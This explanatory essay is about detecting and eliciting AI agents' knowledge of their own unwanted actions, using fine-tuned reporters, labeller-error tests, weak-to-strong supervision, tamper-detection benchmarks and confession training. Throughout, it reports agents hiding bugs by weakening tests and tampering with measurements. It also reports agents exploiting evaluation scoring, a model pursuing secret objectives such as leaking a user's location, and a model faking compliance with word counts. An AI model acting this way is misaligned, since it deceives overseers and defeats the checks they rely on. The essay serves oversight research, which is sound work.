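Suppose an agent copies customer data in 2% of its logged actions, and the labels teach the reporter from scratch to recognise this. If that reduces the reporter's loss on those actions by 0.8 bits, it reduces the average loss over all actions by only 0.016 bits. With 200 labels, this can add at most 3.2 bits to the EDL, less than half of the quick reporter's total. The reporter could therefore have known nothing about a serious kind of action before fine-tuning, and the total EDL would still look like elicitation.

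Developers who care about one kind of action can calculate EDL for that kind separately, using only its training and held-out labels. They would need more than the four examples that 200 random actions contain.

### Many separate things to learn

The standard explanation for the rise in the gradual reporter's EDL per label is the coupon collector's problem. Someone who gets a random coupon in each packet collects new ones quickly at first, but has to buy many packets to find the last few.

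Suppose there are $K = 100$ equally common kinds of action, and the reporter can judge a kind only after it has seen one labelled example. Each kind it learns reduces its loss on such actions by $\Delta = 0.8$ bits. After $n$ labels, or $u = n/K$ labels per kind of action, the expected EDL per label is approximately

$$\Delta\left(\frac{1 - e^{-u}}{u} - e^{-u}\right)$$

This gives 0.07 bits per label after 20 labels, 0.21 after 100 and a maximum of 0.24 after about 179, when the reporter has seen about 83 of the 100 kinds. The figure falls to 0.15 by 500 labels. Seeing all 100 kinds takes about 519 labels on average, and the total levels off at $K\Delta = 80$ bits.

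Early labels add little because the held-out loss is still high. The reporter incurs a loss on each new kind of action when it first sees it, but what it learns helps with only a small share of held-out actions. As it covers more kinds, each label it has already seen helps more often.

A rising curve suggests that the labels taught many separate things, but it doesn't show what they were. An agent might understand exactly what all 100 kinds of action do and still have to learn one by one which of them the team forbids. Its EDL per label would rise even though the labels taught it nothing about what the actions do. To check for this, developers could put the team's policy in every prompt, including those for the held-out test, and measure again. If the rise disappears, the labels were mostly teaching the policy.

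### Learning how to answer

Part of the loss at the start of training may come from the answer format rather than the actions. A model that would normally write a long code review gives a low probability to answering with the single word "flag" or "acceptable". If that probability is about one in a thousand, the format adds roughly 10 bits to the loss on the first label.

Suppose the extra bits fall steadily from 10 on the first label to 2 on the fifth, and are zero after that. They add 10 + 8 + 6 + 4 + 2 = 30 bits, which raises the quick reporter's EDL from 8 to 38. Most of what the data appeared to teach would then be to keep the answer short.

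Learning the answer format can distort the curve as well as the total. Models learn the format early, so EDL per label may drop at first and rise only once the model starts to learn the task. If developers stopped collecting labels during the drop, the curve would look like elicitation, even though more labels would have taught the model the task.

Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer, or teaching the format separately, such as with clear instructions or a few examples in the prompt. For a reporter, developers can keep only the probabilities of the two permitted verdicts and rescale them to add up to one.

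Explanations make the problem worse. If each label comes with a 50-word explanation that takes 2 bits per word to encode, the explanations contribute 100 bits per action and the verdict at most about 1. EDL would then mainly measure how quickly the reporter learned to write like a labeller. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* shows that loss can improve without a matching gain in ability. Its experiments fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on as few as 29 worked solutions written by another model, DeepSeek R1. The 32-billion-parameter model became substantially better at reasoning. The 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter models gained little or got worse, even though their loss on held-out solutions improved.

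### The two patterns in experiments

From these cases and their experiments, Donoway and colleagues derive three signs that should distinguish elicitation from teaching:

| | Elicitation | Teaching |
|---|---|---|
| EDL per example as the data grows | Falls throughout | May rise before it falls |
| Total EDL | Small compared with the improvement | Large compared with the improvement |
| EDL per trained parameter at which a small add-on starts to do worse than full fine-tuning | About 0.01 to 0.1 bits | About 1 bit or more |

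The signs were tested on arithmetic and reasoning tasks, using Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and a model called TinyStories-1B. As the amount of data grew, EDL fell steadily in the elicitation cases but rose at first in the teaching cases. Shuffling the labels reduced it to nearly zero.

In one experiment, the researchers first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication written with an operator sign, and then fine-tuned it on a task that required that skill. The task had shown the pattern of teaching without this preparation, but now showed the pattern of elicitation, and the amount of information needed fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

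The preparation experiment is stronger evidence than the comparison between tasks because it kept the target task the same and changed the model's prior knowledge. Arithmetic and reasoning problems differ in many ways, any of which could affect how fast a model learns from examples. The experiment's design is close to comparing an informed model with an uninformed control, except that the researchers compared how much information each model took from the data as well as its final score.

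*Bits That Count*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, gives the full results. It reports that a single example containing a few bits can sometimes elicit a large share of a model's best performance. Its tasks include arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, following instructions and multi-step reasoning. It does not list judging an agent's actions as a task, and nobody appears to have published EDL figures for a reporter.

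The omission matters because most tasks on that list have answers that don't depend on who is judging. Whether to flag an action depends on both a fact about the action and a standard set by people. The fact and the standard might produce different curves, and a single set of verdicts would combine the two.

Fine-tuning can also elicit existing knowledge at first and teach new knowledge later. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* describes a method that uses no human labels. The model's own predictions, which must be logically consistent, serve as examples for its next round of predictions. With about 2,000 training questions, this method closed 91–99% of the gap between the original models and models fine-tuned on correct labels. With about 30,000 questions, it performed worse than fine-tuning on correct labels, because those labels became more valuable as their number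 grew. The post suggests that larger fine-tuning runs probably teach the model something new. Similarly, if a reporter is trained on tens of thousands of verdicts, the first few hundred might elicit what it already knows, while the rest teach it new knowledge.

### Training very few parameters

Developers can also limit how much a model is able to learn. A parameter stored in 32 bits can hold at most 32 bits of information, so fine-tuning that changes 100 parameters cannot write more than 3,200 bits into the model.

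*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, tested how far such small changes go. Its experiments trained only a few randomly chosen parameters, so the choice itself could not contain information about the task. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, still a tiny share of a model that has billions. As the number of trained parameters increased, the share of the gap recovered followed a logistic curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

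For tasks with long answers, 100 parameters seem too few to store the whole ability. That argument is weaker for flags, because 200 yes-or-no verdicts contain at most about 200 bits. *How Many Bits Can an Adapter Write?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) found that small add-ons store a couple of bits per trained parameter when the rest of the model stays fixed. At 2 bits each, 100 parameters could hold every verdict in the training set. Storing those verdicts would not explain the reporter's score on new actions, but the parameter limit alone would not show that the score came from knowledge the model already had.

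The thresholds for EDL per parameter are difficult to use with so few bits. An elicited reporter with an EDL of 8 bits should start to perform worse when the number of trained parameters falls below a threshold somewhere between 80 and 800. For a taught reporter with an EDL of 80 bits, that threshold should be about 80. The two ranges meet, so developers who knew only how many parameters each reporter needed could not tell which was which. Donoway and colleagues describe the thresholds as empirical observations that still lack a theoretical explanation.

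The number of parameters needed also depends on the training method. According to *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), supervised fine-tuning needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than reinforcement learning does. A large update under supervised fine-tuning may therefore be poor evidence that the model lacked the ability, since the size may partly come from training the model to imitate given answers word for word.

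### Comparing one EDL with another

EDL has the same problem, because it depends on the training algorithm as well as on the model and the labels. The learning rate sets how much the model's weights change after each batch. Suppose developers retrain the quick reporter at a tenth of the original rate, and its loss takes 100 labels to drop instead of 10. Its EDL rises from 8 to 80 bits, the same as the gradual reporter's, although the model started with the same knowledge as before.

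Donoway and colleagues regard this dependence as meaningful, since some training procedures extract information more efficiently than others. It is mostly a nuisance for someone who wants to know what the agent already knew, because it means there is no fixed number of bits above which fine-tuning counts as teaching.

Developers can get around this by measuring reference tasks with the same model, settings and number of labels. One could be a judgement that the untrained agent already makes reliably when given a well-worded question. Another could be a judgement about programs in an invented language, which the agent cannot have seen before but can learn from examples. Coin-toss facts would not work as the second reference, because their EDL is zero. If the curve for flagging bad edits resembles the curve for the familiar task and not the one for the invented language, that is fairly good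 evidence that the agent already had most of what it needed.

Small numbers of bits are also hard to measure. Suppose the losses on individual labels have a standard deviation of 0.5 bits, which is plausible when most losses are near zero and a few are several bits. The total for 200 labels then varies by about 7 bits between samples. A held-out test of 200 actions adds an error of about the same size, and the combined error of around 10 bits is larger than the quick reporter's entire EDL. With that much error, we can distinguish an EDL of 8 bits from one of 80, but not from one of 15. A larger held-out test reduces the error from the test, and repeating the training on several fresh samples of labels reduces the error from the training labels.

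Donoway and colleagues developed the measure for supervised fine-tuning, in which every example comes with the right answer. They say it would need further work for reinforcement learning or training on human preferences. If developers reward a reporter for flags that reviewers later confirm, the examples have no given labels over which to sum the model's loss in the same way.

### What a small EDL leaves open

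Even an accurate EDL measures only how much better the reporter has become at predicting labels. Donoway and colleagues stress that it does not measure understanding. A reporter could reach the same EDL by reading the code, by noticing that bad edits tend to have vague notes, or by doing some of both.

The held-out labels usually come from the same people as the training labels, so EDL cannot distinguish correct verdicts from predictable mistakes. If a reporter learns to repeat the reviewers' systematic errors, EDL counts this as generalisable structure, just as it would count a real insight into the code.

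When EDL is small and the reporter has improved a lot, the labels probably drew on something the model already had, but that may have been an ability to predict the labeller. Harris and colleagues conclude from earlier research that models often have relevant knowledge before they reliably express it, and the same may be true of knowledge about how reviewers react. Eight bits could select "what would a reviewer say about this edit?" as easily as "does this edit hide a bug?". A large EDL doesn't prove imitation either, since a reporter can also learn from labels to recognise bad edits.

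## Testing reports where the labeller is wrong

When a model understands what an action did, a direct translator and a human simulator give different verdicts only where the labeller is wrong. Evaluators can therefore tell which of the two a reporter is by collecting actions the labeller misjudged (labeller-error cases) and checking the reporter's verdicts on them.

The correct verdicts have to come from a source that was not used in the fine-tuning. The reporter also needs access to whatever the labeller missed. If it never receives the edited file, a wrong verdict shows only that it couldn't see the file.

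### Collecting the labeller's mistakes

Evaluators can cause labelling mistakes by withholding evidence. They give the labeller only the agent's summary and the test results, and give the reporter and a second person the complete record. When the summary leaves out a bad edit, the labeller approves it. This method takes little effort, but all the mistakes come from missing evidence. A reporter could do well on them and still repeat the mistakes that reviewers make even when they can see the test file.

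Another way to find labellers' mistakes is to pay experts to check their verdicts, which researchers call sandwiching. But experts make mistakes too. Suppose labellers get 100 of 1,000 verdicts wrong and experts get a random 2% wrong. The experts will disagree with the labellers on about 116 actions, of which the labellers got 98 wrong and the experts got 18 wrong. Scored against the experts' verdicts on these actions, a reporter that was always right would get only 84%. Asking a second expert to settle each disagreement would remove most of the 18 expert mistakes.

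Someone can also plant an error by adding a flaw to an action that looked fine. They then know the new version is worse, even if they never established how good the original was. The changed action becomes a labeller-error case when a labeller misses the flaw. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2024 talk about experiments at OpenAI, recommends planted flaws but warns that it is hard to make them resemble natural ones. In one of those experiments, people added bugs to ChatGPT's answers to coding questions, and the researchers trained a model to point them out. After training, the model missed far fewer planted bugs. The researchers also tested whether its help made people better at judging ordinary solutions written by a model, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

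A model can also produce cases where the labeller is wrong. In another experiment from the talk, a "sneaky" model learned to write wrong solutions that a smaller model would accept as correct, using school mathematics problems. Replacing the smaller model with a labeller would produce many such cases, and they would probably be harder than the ones people think of.

Finally, evaluators can wait to see whether approved actions cause harm. For example, a change that passed review in March may corrupt a customer's invoices in May. These cases occur naturally, but they include only the harm that somebody noticed, and some outcomes are too harmful to wait for. A bad outcome also doesn't always mean the labeller was wrong, because a sensible action can turn out badly through bad luck, and people who knew all the relevant facts might still approve of it.

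### One thousand held-out actions

In a hypothetical example, developers fine-tune a reporter on ordinary labellers' verdicts, then test it on 1,000 actions held out of training. The same labellers judged these actions and got 100 of them wrong. The reporter gives the correct verdict on 85 of those 100. An uninformed control, which had the same fine-tuning but lacks knowledge of what the edits do, gets 12 of them right. Both models also get 880 of the other 900 right.

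| | Reporter | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Correct where the labeller was right (of 900) | 880 | 880 |
| Correct where the labeller was wrong (of 100) | 85 | 12 |
| Agrees with the labeller (of 1,000) | 895 | 968 |
| Correct overall (of 1,000) | 965 | 892 |

An ordinary held-out test measures agreement with the labels, so it counts an error each time the reporter is right and the labeller is wrong. On this test, the control scores 96.8% and the reporter 89.5%. Developers who chose between the two models by these scores would deploy the control, which repeats the labellers' mistakes.

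Overall accuracy ranks the models correctly, but it makes the difference between them look modest, at 7.3 percentage points. It can also fail to show the difference at all. A reporter that got 815 of the 900 correctly labelled cases right and 85 of the 100 mislabelled ones would be 90% accurate, the same as a reporter that copied every label.

The reporter's 85 correct answers show that it isn't simply imitating these labellers, but they don't show where its knowledge came from. Most of the labels on similar edits may have been right, and any model could have learned the correct rule from them. This is unlikely, because the control was trained on the same labels and got only 12 of the 100 cases right, repeating the labellers' mistakes in the other 88. The control learned those mistakes from the labels, so the reporter must have drawn on something the control lacked.

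The gap of 73 points has a standard error of about 5, so chance is not a serious concern. Even 20 labeller-error cases would be enough to detect a difference this large.

The results on the other 900 actions matter too. If all 100 mistakes were bad edits that labellers had approved, a reporter that flagged 85% of all actions would also get about 85 of the 100 right, but it would raise hundreds of false alarms on acceptable edits. The set should therefore also include acceptable edits that labellers objected to, such as a proper correction to a test.

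For a real agent, developers could replace the control with a smaller model that understands code less well. But the smaller model would differ from the agent in many other ways, so a low score from it would be less informative.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

The largest experiments of this kind use a small model as the labeller. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used base models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, so the labels contained natural mistakes. They then fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels and, for comparison, another copy of the larger model on correct answers.

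Their measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

The strong ceiling is the score of the copy that learned from correct answers. PGR is 0 if the student does no better than its supervisor and 1 if it reaches the ceiling. In one experiment, the supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that got 56.6% of a set of pictures right. A stronger vision model reached 64.2% after training on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% after training on correct ones, so its PGR was (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6), or about 0.42.

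A student can beat its supervisor only by being right where the supervisor is wrong. The reporter in the example above gains 85 correct verdicts this way and loses 20 elsewhere, so its accuracy is 6.5 percentage points higher than the labellers'. If the ceiling were 98%, its PGR would be 0.81.

On almost all tasks, and for almost all pairs of models, the students beat their supervisors, but by very different amounts.

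| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary fine-tuning | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as ethics and common sense | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the models were close in size | Passing the labels through models of intermediate size |
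| Predicting which ChatGPT reply people prefer | About 10%, rarely over 20% | First training the student on the text of the replies, without the preferences |

The confidence reward made the most difference. It lets the student keep an answer it is confident in when the label disagrees. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. But it strengthens whatever answer the student already favours. If a reporter is most confident about what a reviewer would say, the reward could strengthen its tendency to imitate the reviewer.

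Predicting people's preferences is the task most like flagging unwanted actions, and it gave the worst results. Burns and colleagues list the reason as an open question. Part of the reason may be that which reply is better depends on people's standards, whereas most chess positions in the set have one best move.

A high PGR also doesn't show whether the student already had the knowledge, because the formula compares the student with its supervisor rather than with an equally large model that lacks the knowledge. The ceiling doesn't settle this either, since fine-tuning on correct answers may teach a model new knowledge as well as elicit what it already has.

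### Which mistakes the student copies

The students did imitate their supervisors to some extent. If a supervisor is 80% accurate, a student that is always right agrees with it 80% of the time, so any higher agreement means the student has copied some mistakes. In the 2023 experiments, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy.

Copying increased during training. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the labels. If the researchers stopped training at the best moment, which they could identify only by checking the correct answers, they recovered about 15 points more of the gap on the language tasks and about 5 more on the preference task. This suggests testing a reporter on labeller-error cases at several points during fine-tuning. A score that falls from 85 to 40 would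 show that the model had the knowledge and that the later labels trained it not to use it.

Larger students copied fewer of the labeller's mistakes than smaller ones did, contrary to the worry that more capable models are better imitators. But the labeller was a small language model, and the students had probably never had reason to learn how such a model goes wrong, whereas they had read an enormous amount about how people judge things. Burns and colleagues consider this one of the main reasons their setting may be easier than human supervision.

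They tested this by adding a sentence to every question stating whether the supervisor thought the answer was correct, which made the supervisor trivially easy to imitate. The share of the gap recovered by ordinary fine-tuning fell from around 20% to 0.2%. With the confidence reward, it fell from around 80% to under 5%. A reporter could have the same problem if it can predict a reviewer's verdict nearly as easily as it could read it.

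How much a student copies its labels' mistakes depends on the kind of mistake as well as the labels' accuracy. In a small experiment on science questions, Burns and colleagues compared sets of labels that were equally accurate. In one set, the mistakes came from a simple classifier that used some of the student's own features. The student could reproduce this classifier exactly, and ended up hardly more accurate than it. In another set, the mistakes were random, and the student became much more accurate than its labels. When the researchers added random mistakes to the classifier's labels, the student averaged those out but kept the systematic ones, so it recovered to roughly the classifier's own accuracy.

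This is because a model learns the most likely label for each kind of action. If reviewers mislabel a random 10% of all edits, 90% of the labels on every kind of edit are still right, and the best prediction is the correct verdict. But if the same number of mistakes falls on edits with a note that the old test is outdated, most labels on those edits may be wrong, and the best prediction is the wrong verdict. This is also why systematic errors favour the simulator in training.

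A case where the labeller is wrong is therefore informative only if a model could have learned the mistake. Developers can check this by asking other labellers to judge the same action without seeing the earlier verdict. If labellers slip at random 10% of the time, about one in ten of the new verdicts will repeat the mistake. If nine in ten repeat it, the case belongs in the test. The uninformed control is a second check, since it should repeat learnable mistakes but correctly judge most actions where the labeller slipped at random.

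### Weak supervision since 2023

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) has since confirmed in theory that a student can beat its teacher without having much to elicit. It studies linear regression, with a teacher and a student that choose from the same set of possible rules. The number of examples the teacher labels matters in this setting, and a regression has none of the knowledge that a language model gets from pretraining. Beating the labeller is therefore evidence against pure imitation, but it is only weak evidence of elicitation unless a control fails to do the same.

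*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's error and traces them mainly to the weak model and the training objective. It also advises against training for too long, which fits the fall in accuracy that Burns and colleagues saw. According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a student inherits only some of its supervisor's errors, and which ones depends on the student, so the most accurate supervisor isn't always the best one to learn from. Developers choosing between two groups of reviewers should therefore compare the reporters trained on each group's labels, as well as the reviewers' error rates.

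The highest recovery figure comes from an experiment in which AI agents did the research. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters was the teacher and one with 4 billion was the student. Two people spent seven days improving methods from earlier work and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a chat dataset. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days and reached 0.97.

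The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gain from this apparently near-complete solution vanished in production. In a technical post, Anthropic adds that the agents exploited the scoring in ways nobody had anticipated, and calls evaluation design the new bottleneck. The agents could use an evaluation server while they worked, so the correct answers could guide their choice of method. Burns and colleagues also checked their methods against correct answers many times, but kept their largest model and about half of the language tasks out of those checks.

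If developers pick the best of 50 versions of a reporter by testing them on 100 cases where the labeller is wrong, those cases have become a kind of training data. The final test also needs fresh cases of this kind.

More generally, labels can be confident but wrong when the examples change. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes how such labels can derail a student's learning, and proposes learning when to trust the teacher. It also notes that students with weak teachers have consistently performed worse than models trained on correct answers.

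### Falsified measurements

A labeller can also be wrong because the agent falsified the evidence. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets for studying this. Each example describes some actions and includes several yes-or-no measurements of whether they achieved the desired result. The measurements are always right in the trusted examples, but in the untrusted ones they may all be positive even though the result is bad, which the paper calls a fake positive.

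Developers may train a detector on both trusted and untrusted examples, but they know the true result only for the trusted ones. The detector has to rank real positives above fake ones, and its score works like the score for the probes on quirky models.

One set turns ARC's vault into short Python programs. Each program puts a diamond in a list, and a protector and a robber each act on it. Three measurements then check the shine, the hardness and the printed description of the contents. In one fake positive, the robber takes the diamond and leaves a rock that is just as hard, while the protector has already overwritten the other two checks. Another set contains stories about an AI that must reach a profit target and sometimes forges a bank's website to fool the auditor. In a third, the task is to judge whether a text meets a condition when other edits can produce the same signs.

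The remaining set is closest to the coding agent. It contains programs and their test results, and a fake positive is a wrong program that passes every test. For example, a function that should add two numbers doubles the first instead, but passes because the tests check only 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

The obvious method is to train a detector on the trusted examples and hope that it learns the true result rather than the measurements. The researchers had more success with a method that uses failed attempts at tampering. They first trained a model to predict all the measurements, then trained a probe on its internal state to recognise examples where some measurements are positive and others negative, which probably means that something has interfered with them. Successful tampering may look similar inside the model, even though the measurements all agree.

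On the vault programs, this probe did much better than simple training. It was also the best method on the stories and the edited texts. Some of the simple detectors did worse than guessing on the stories because they ranked fake positives above real ones. No method helped much with the wrong programs. The models were poor at predicting the test results and scored low even after training on the true results. They may have lacked the knowledge of these programs that the methods were meant to elicit, so this failure isn't evidence that the methods miss knowledge a model has.

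Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the tests in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. The probe scored 0.985 on the vault and 0.961 on the stories, up from 0.95 and 0.86. The researchers suspect that small differences in the starting model explain the change and caution against comparing the figures directly.

Their own method, ACE, is useful for a reporter because it makes the two interpretations of the labels explicit. It trains two classifiers that both fit the trusted labels, and pushes them to disagree confidently on the unlabelled examples where they already disagree most. One might track the diamond and the other the measurements. ACE used no measurements from the untrusted examples, but it came within 0.01 of the probe on the vault and clearly beat the simple detectors on the stories.

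Developers could train two reporters on the agent's actions in the same way. They could then choose between them using a few of the cases where the labeller is wrong, and test the choice on the rest. But the two reporters might differ over something irrelevant, such as the length of an edit. ACE also needs an estimate of how often the two interpretations disagree, and it does worse when that estimate is poor.

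In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) looked for unusual internal activity in quirky models. Their detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked on every model and task.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) separates truth from expectation more directly. In its experiments, Llama-3.3-70B was told to pretend to be a dishonest person, so the user expected false statements rather than true ones. Probes trained to recognise one of five types of truth worked on the other four, but did poorly on these statements and when the model lied to please the user. These probes read the model's internal state, so a reporter that writes out its verdict might behave differently. Still, the probes did poorly only in the cases where a labeller's expectation differs from the truth.

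### Simulating a better-informed evaluator

The main objection to testing on cases the labeller got wrong is that somebody had to know the right answers. A reporter that passes may be simulating the expert who built the test instead of the hurried reviewer who supplied the labels. ARC raised the same problem about deliberately tampering with the vault.

Suppose an evaluator initially sees a 60% chance that the reporter simulates ordinary reviewers, a 30% chance that it is a direct translator and a 10% chance that it simulates experts. A score of 85 out of 100 practically rules out the ordinary reviewers. A translator and an expert simulator would both be expected to score high, so the odds between them stay at three to one, which now means 75% and 25%. More cases of the same kind won't change that ratio.

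Even so, an expert simulator is a much better reporter than an imitator of hurried reviewers. To predict what an expert would say about an edited test, it has to work out what the expert would find in the file, which the ordinary labels didn't contain. It therefore uses the model's own knowledge about the edit, up to what the expert could discover. For many of the coding agent's actions, a reviewer with a full day could discover everything that matters.

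The source of the labels also makes an expert simulator less likely. If training favours whatever predicts the labels best, it should favour a simulator of the people who wrote them. Where those people make systematic mistakes, an expert simulator disagrees with the labels as often as a direct translator does, so fitting the labels doesn't favour it over the direct translator. This argument holds only if the experts' verdicts are kept out of both the fine-tuning and the choice between reporters. It is also weaker for a model that was pretrained on a lot of expert opinion and tends to answer as an expert would.

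Evaluators can also test the reporter on cases that the experts got wrong. Suppose experts spent a day on each of 40 code changes and approved them all, but months later every one turned out to have corrupted data for a reason already visible in the code. A reporter that flagged 30 of them at the time, with few false alarms elsewhere, was not simulating those experts. If it missed most of these changes but was accurate elsewhere, that would be good evidence that it was simulating them. The same comparison works at lower levels of review, with reviewers who have ten minutes, an hour or a day.

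However, someone eventually discovered the corrupted data. A reporter could in principle simulate a person who knows everything that people will ever be able to check. It would agree with the direct translator on every possible test and differ only on actions that nobody can check. *Super(ficial)-alignment*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, raises the related concern that a strong model may behave well in the areas its weak supervisor knows about but badly elsewhere.

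How much this matters depends on what the reporter is for. For an edit to a unit test, a good score on labeller-error cases is strong evidence about similar edits, because people can check a fresh sample at any time. For an agent's redesign of a system too large for anyone to understand, developers would have to assume that the reporter treats actions people can't check the same way it treats actions they can. A critic in the discussion of *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, a post about the 2023 benchmark, doubts that people can build robust, overlapping measurements for most of the important tasks they will want AI systems to do. If the critic is right, nobody will be able to check many of the important actions.

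## Training on data that does not contain the answer

Evaluators can collect labeller-error cases only where somebody eventually finds out what the agent did. The fine-tuning data provides a different kind of evidence. If it contains nothing about a particular unwanted action, and the fine-tuned model reports that action correctly, the model can't have learned from the data that the action happened.

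Suppose developers fine-tune a copy of the coding agent on a few hundred school quiz questions about topics like rivers and cell biology, with each answer followed by a truthful statement of whether it was right. They then ask the copy about a session in which the agent weakened a test to hide a rounding bug. If the copy names the test and explains what the old version would have caught, it didn't learn those facts from the quiz. It probably didn't learn from the quiz that weakening a test is unwanted, either. But the quiz may well have taught it to admit such actions when asked.

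### Premises and hidden overlap

The argument has four premises:

1. The fine-tuning data contains neither the fact nor anything that correlates with it.
2. The data does not teach a skill that the model needs to work the fact out.
3. The evaluator's question does not give the answer away.
4. The model is right more often than a guess would be.

Training data can contain correlations that are easy to overlook. Suppose it includes sessions in which other coding agents faced impossible tasks, and 80% of those agents cheated. A model could learn to report cheating whenever a task looks impossible. It would be right in about 80% of similar sessions, even if it had learned nothing about what the agents did. Evaluators can detect this by adding sessions in which agents faced the same tasks and did not cheat.

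Fine-tuning data can also teach a skill that lets the model work out a fact the data never mentions. Examples of code review might teach a model to trace how a changed line affects a calculation, and the model could then use that skill to find a bug hidden in an unfamiliar edit. The evidence would be in the code, but the model would have learned to interpret it from the fine-tuning. Quiz questions are safer training data because they have little to do with code and so are less likely to teach this skill.

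Open-ended questions are harder to answer correctly by guessing. A model that always answers "yes" when asked whether it cheated will correctly admit every real cheat. If the evaluator instead asks what the agent did, and there are 500 test files, a random guess has only a 1 in 500 chance of naming the right one.

Data without human labels can still leak the answer. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* gives an example from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The method let a model choose its own labels as long as they were logically consistent, but the consistency rule for this set came from the answer key. One question asks for the biggest European city that does not host its national government, and the candidate answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. The key marks all four as wrong, so the rule required the model to give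 them the same label. They can't all be right, so the only sensible label is "false". A model could therefore label Saint Petersburg correctly without knowing anything about the city.

The argument still holds if the test data overlaps with the model's original training data, because fine-tuning would elicit knowledge from that training. The overlap can still mislead an evaluator if the model has memorised a benchmark's answers but cannot judge such cases in general.

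### From quiz mistakes to secret objectives

Li and colleagues came close to this design when they trained GPT-4.1 to admit wrong quiz answers and then asked it about secret objectives. They trained the model to give both right and wrong answers to the same 385 questions, and to follow each answer with an honest statement about it.

The secret objectives were to favour an expensive airline, share the user's location with an outside email address, obtain the user's email address and send the user a suspicious link. The researchers collected 20 runs of each task with the secret objective and 20 without it, then questioned the model ten times about each run. The runs without a secret objective show whether the model confesses even when it had none.

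The table gives F1 scores for two questions on each topic. F1 combines the share of secret objectives that the model admitted with the share of its admissions that were true, and a perfect score is 1.

| Topic of the questions | Original GPT-4.1 | Fine-tuned model, on its own runs | Fine-tuned model, on the original's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret objective | 0.00 and 0.02 | 0.98 and 0.96 | 0.90 and 0.93 |
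| Honesty and transparency | 0.03 and 0.13 | 0.84 and 0.84 | 0.86 and 0.81 |
| Compliance with rules | 0.13 and 0.02 | 0.89 and 0.81 | 0.87 and 0.70 |
| Harm | 0.00 and 0.00 | 0.32 and 0.55 | 0.22 and 0.51 |

The last column is useful to developers who want to leave the agent unchanged and fine-tune a separate copy to report on it. When the copy only had to say whether there was a secret objective, it did almost as well as a model reporting on itself.

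The researchers also asked what the objective was. They divided each objective into three details, such as the outside email address, and counted a detail only if it appeared in at least half of the ten interviews about a run. The fine-tuned model revealed 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none. Nobody could guess that email address, and no quiz question contained it, so these answers are much better evidence than a correct "yes".

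However, the address was in the model's instructions, so a reviewer with access to them would have found the secret objective at once. The model also confessed to what it had been told to do whether or not it had succeeded, and it completed the secret task in 45% to 100% of runs, depending on the task. An agent that edits a test usually has no instruction that describes the edit as cheating. It would have to recognise the cheating from its own actions, and the experiment didn't test whether a model can do that.

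Li and colleagues list other limits. An instruction to keep quiet may be a weaker reason for concealment than a goal acquired in training. A model may also be unable to describe such a goal, however honest it is. And because confessing meant disobeying the instruction to keep the objective confidential, a less obedient model would also confess more.

Some evidence supports this last explanation. When the researchers gave GPT-4.1 developer instructions that conflicted with a user's request, it followed the developer 72% of the time before the fine-tuning and 61% afterwards. The drop came from training the model to give wrong answers. Training on the admissions alone avoided most of the drop, but then the model revealed no details of its secret objectives on any task. The researchers doubt that disobedience is the main cause. The drop of 11 percentage points does look small compared with the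 change from almost no confessions to nearly all, but the same part of the training data produced both effects.

Their most relevant experiment for a reporter separated what is true from what the model believes. They chose very hard questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong in all ten attempts, usually with the same wrong answer. In one training set, the model's statements about its answers matched the truth, and in another they matched its mistaken belief, so it called its wrong answer right. Training on the truth mostly removed the tendency to confess secret objectives, while training on the mistaken belief kept much of it.

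This makes sense if the training teaches a model to report what it believes. Labels that contradict its beliefs would teach it to report what somebody else thinks. Developers might therefore get better results by fine-tuning a reporter only on actions the agent already understands, even if this means leaving out correct labels on difficult ones. Labelling mistakes could have a similar effect. When the researchers reversed a random 10% of the honest statements, the model confessed less.

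### Rewarding a separate confession

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training that deals more directly with rule-breaking. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers a user, it is told to write a confession that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A judge model scores the confession for honesty. That score does not affect the reward for the answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting a violation.

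In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put a word count after each sentence to make the letter appear to comply. It labeled the first sentence as 12 words, but that sentence has 11. In its confession, the model reported that the letter did not meet the requirement.

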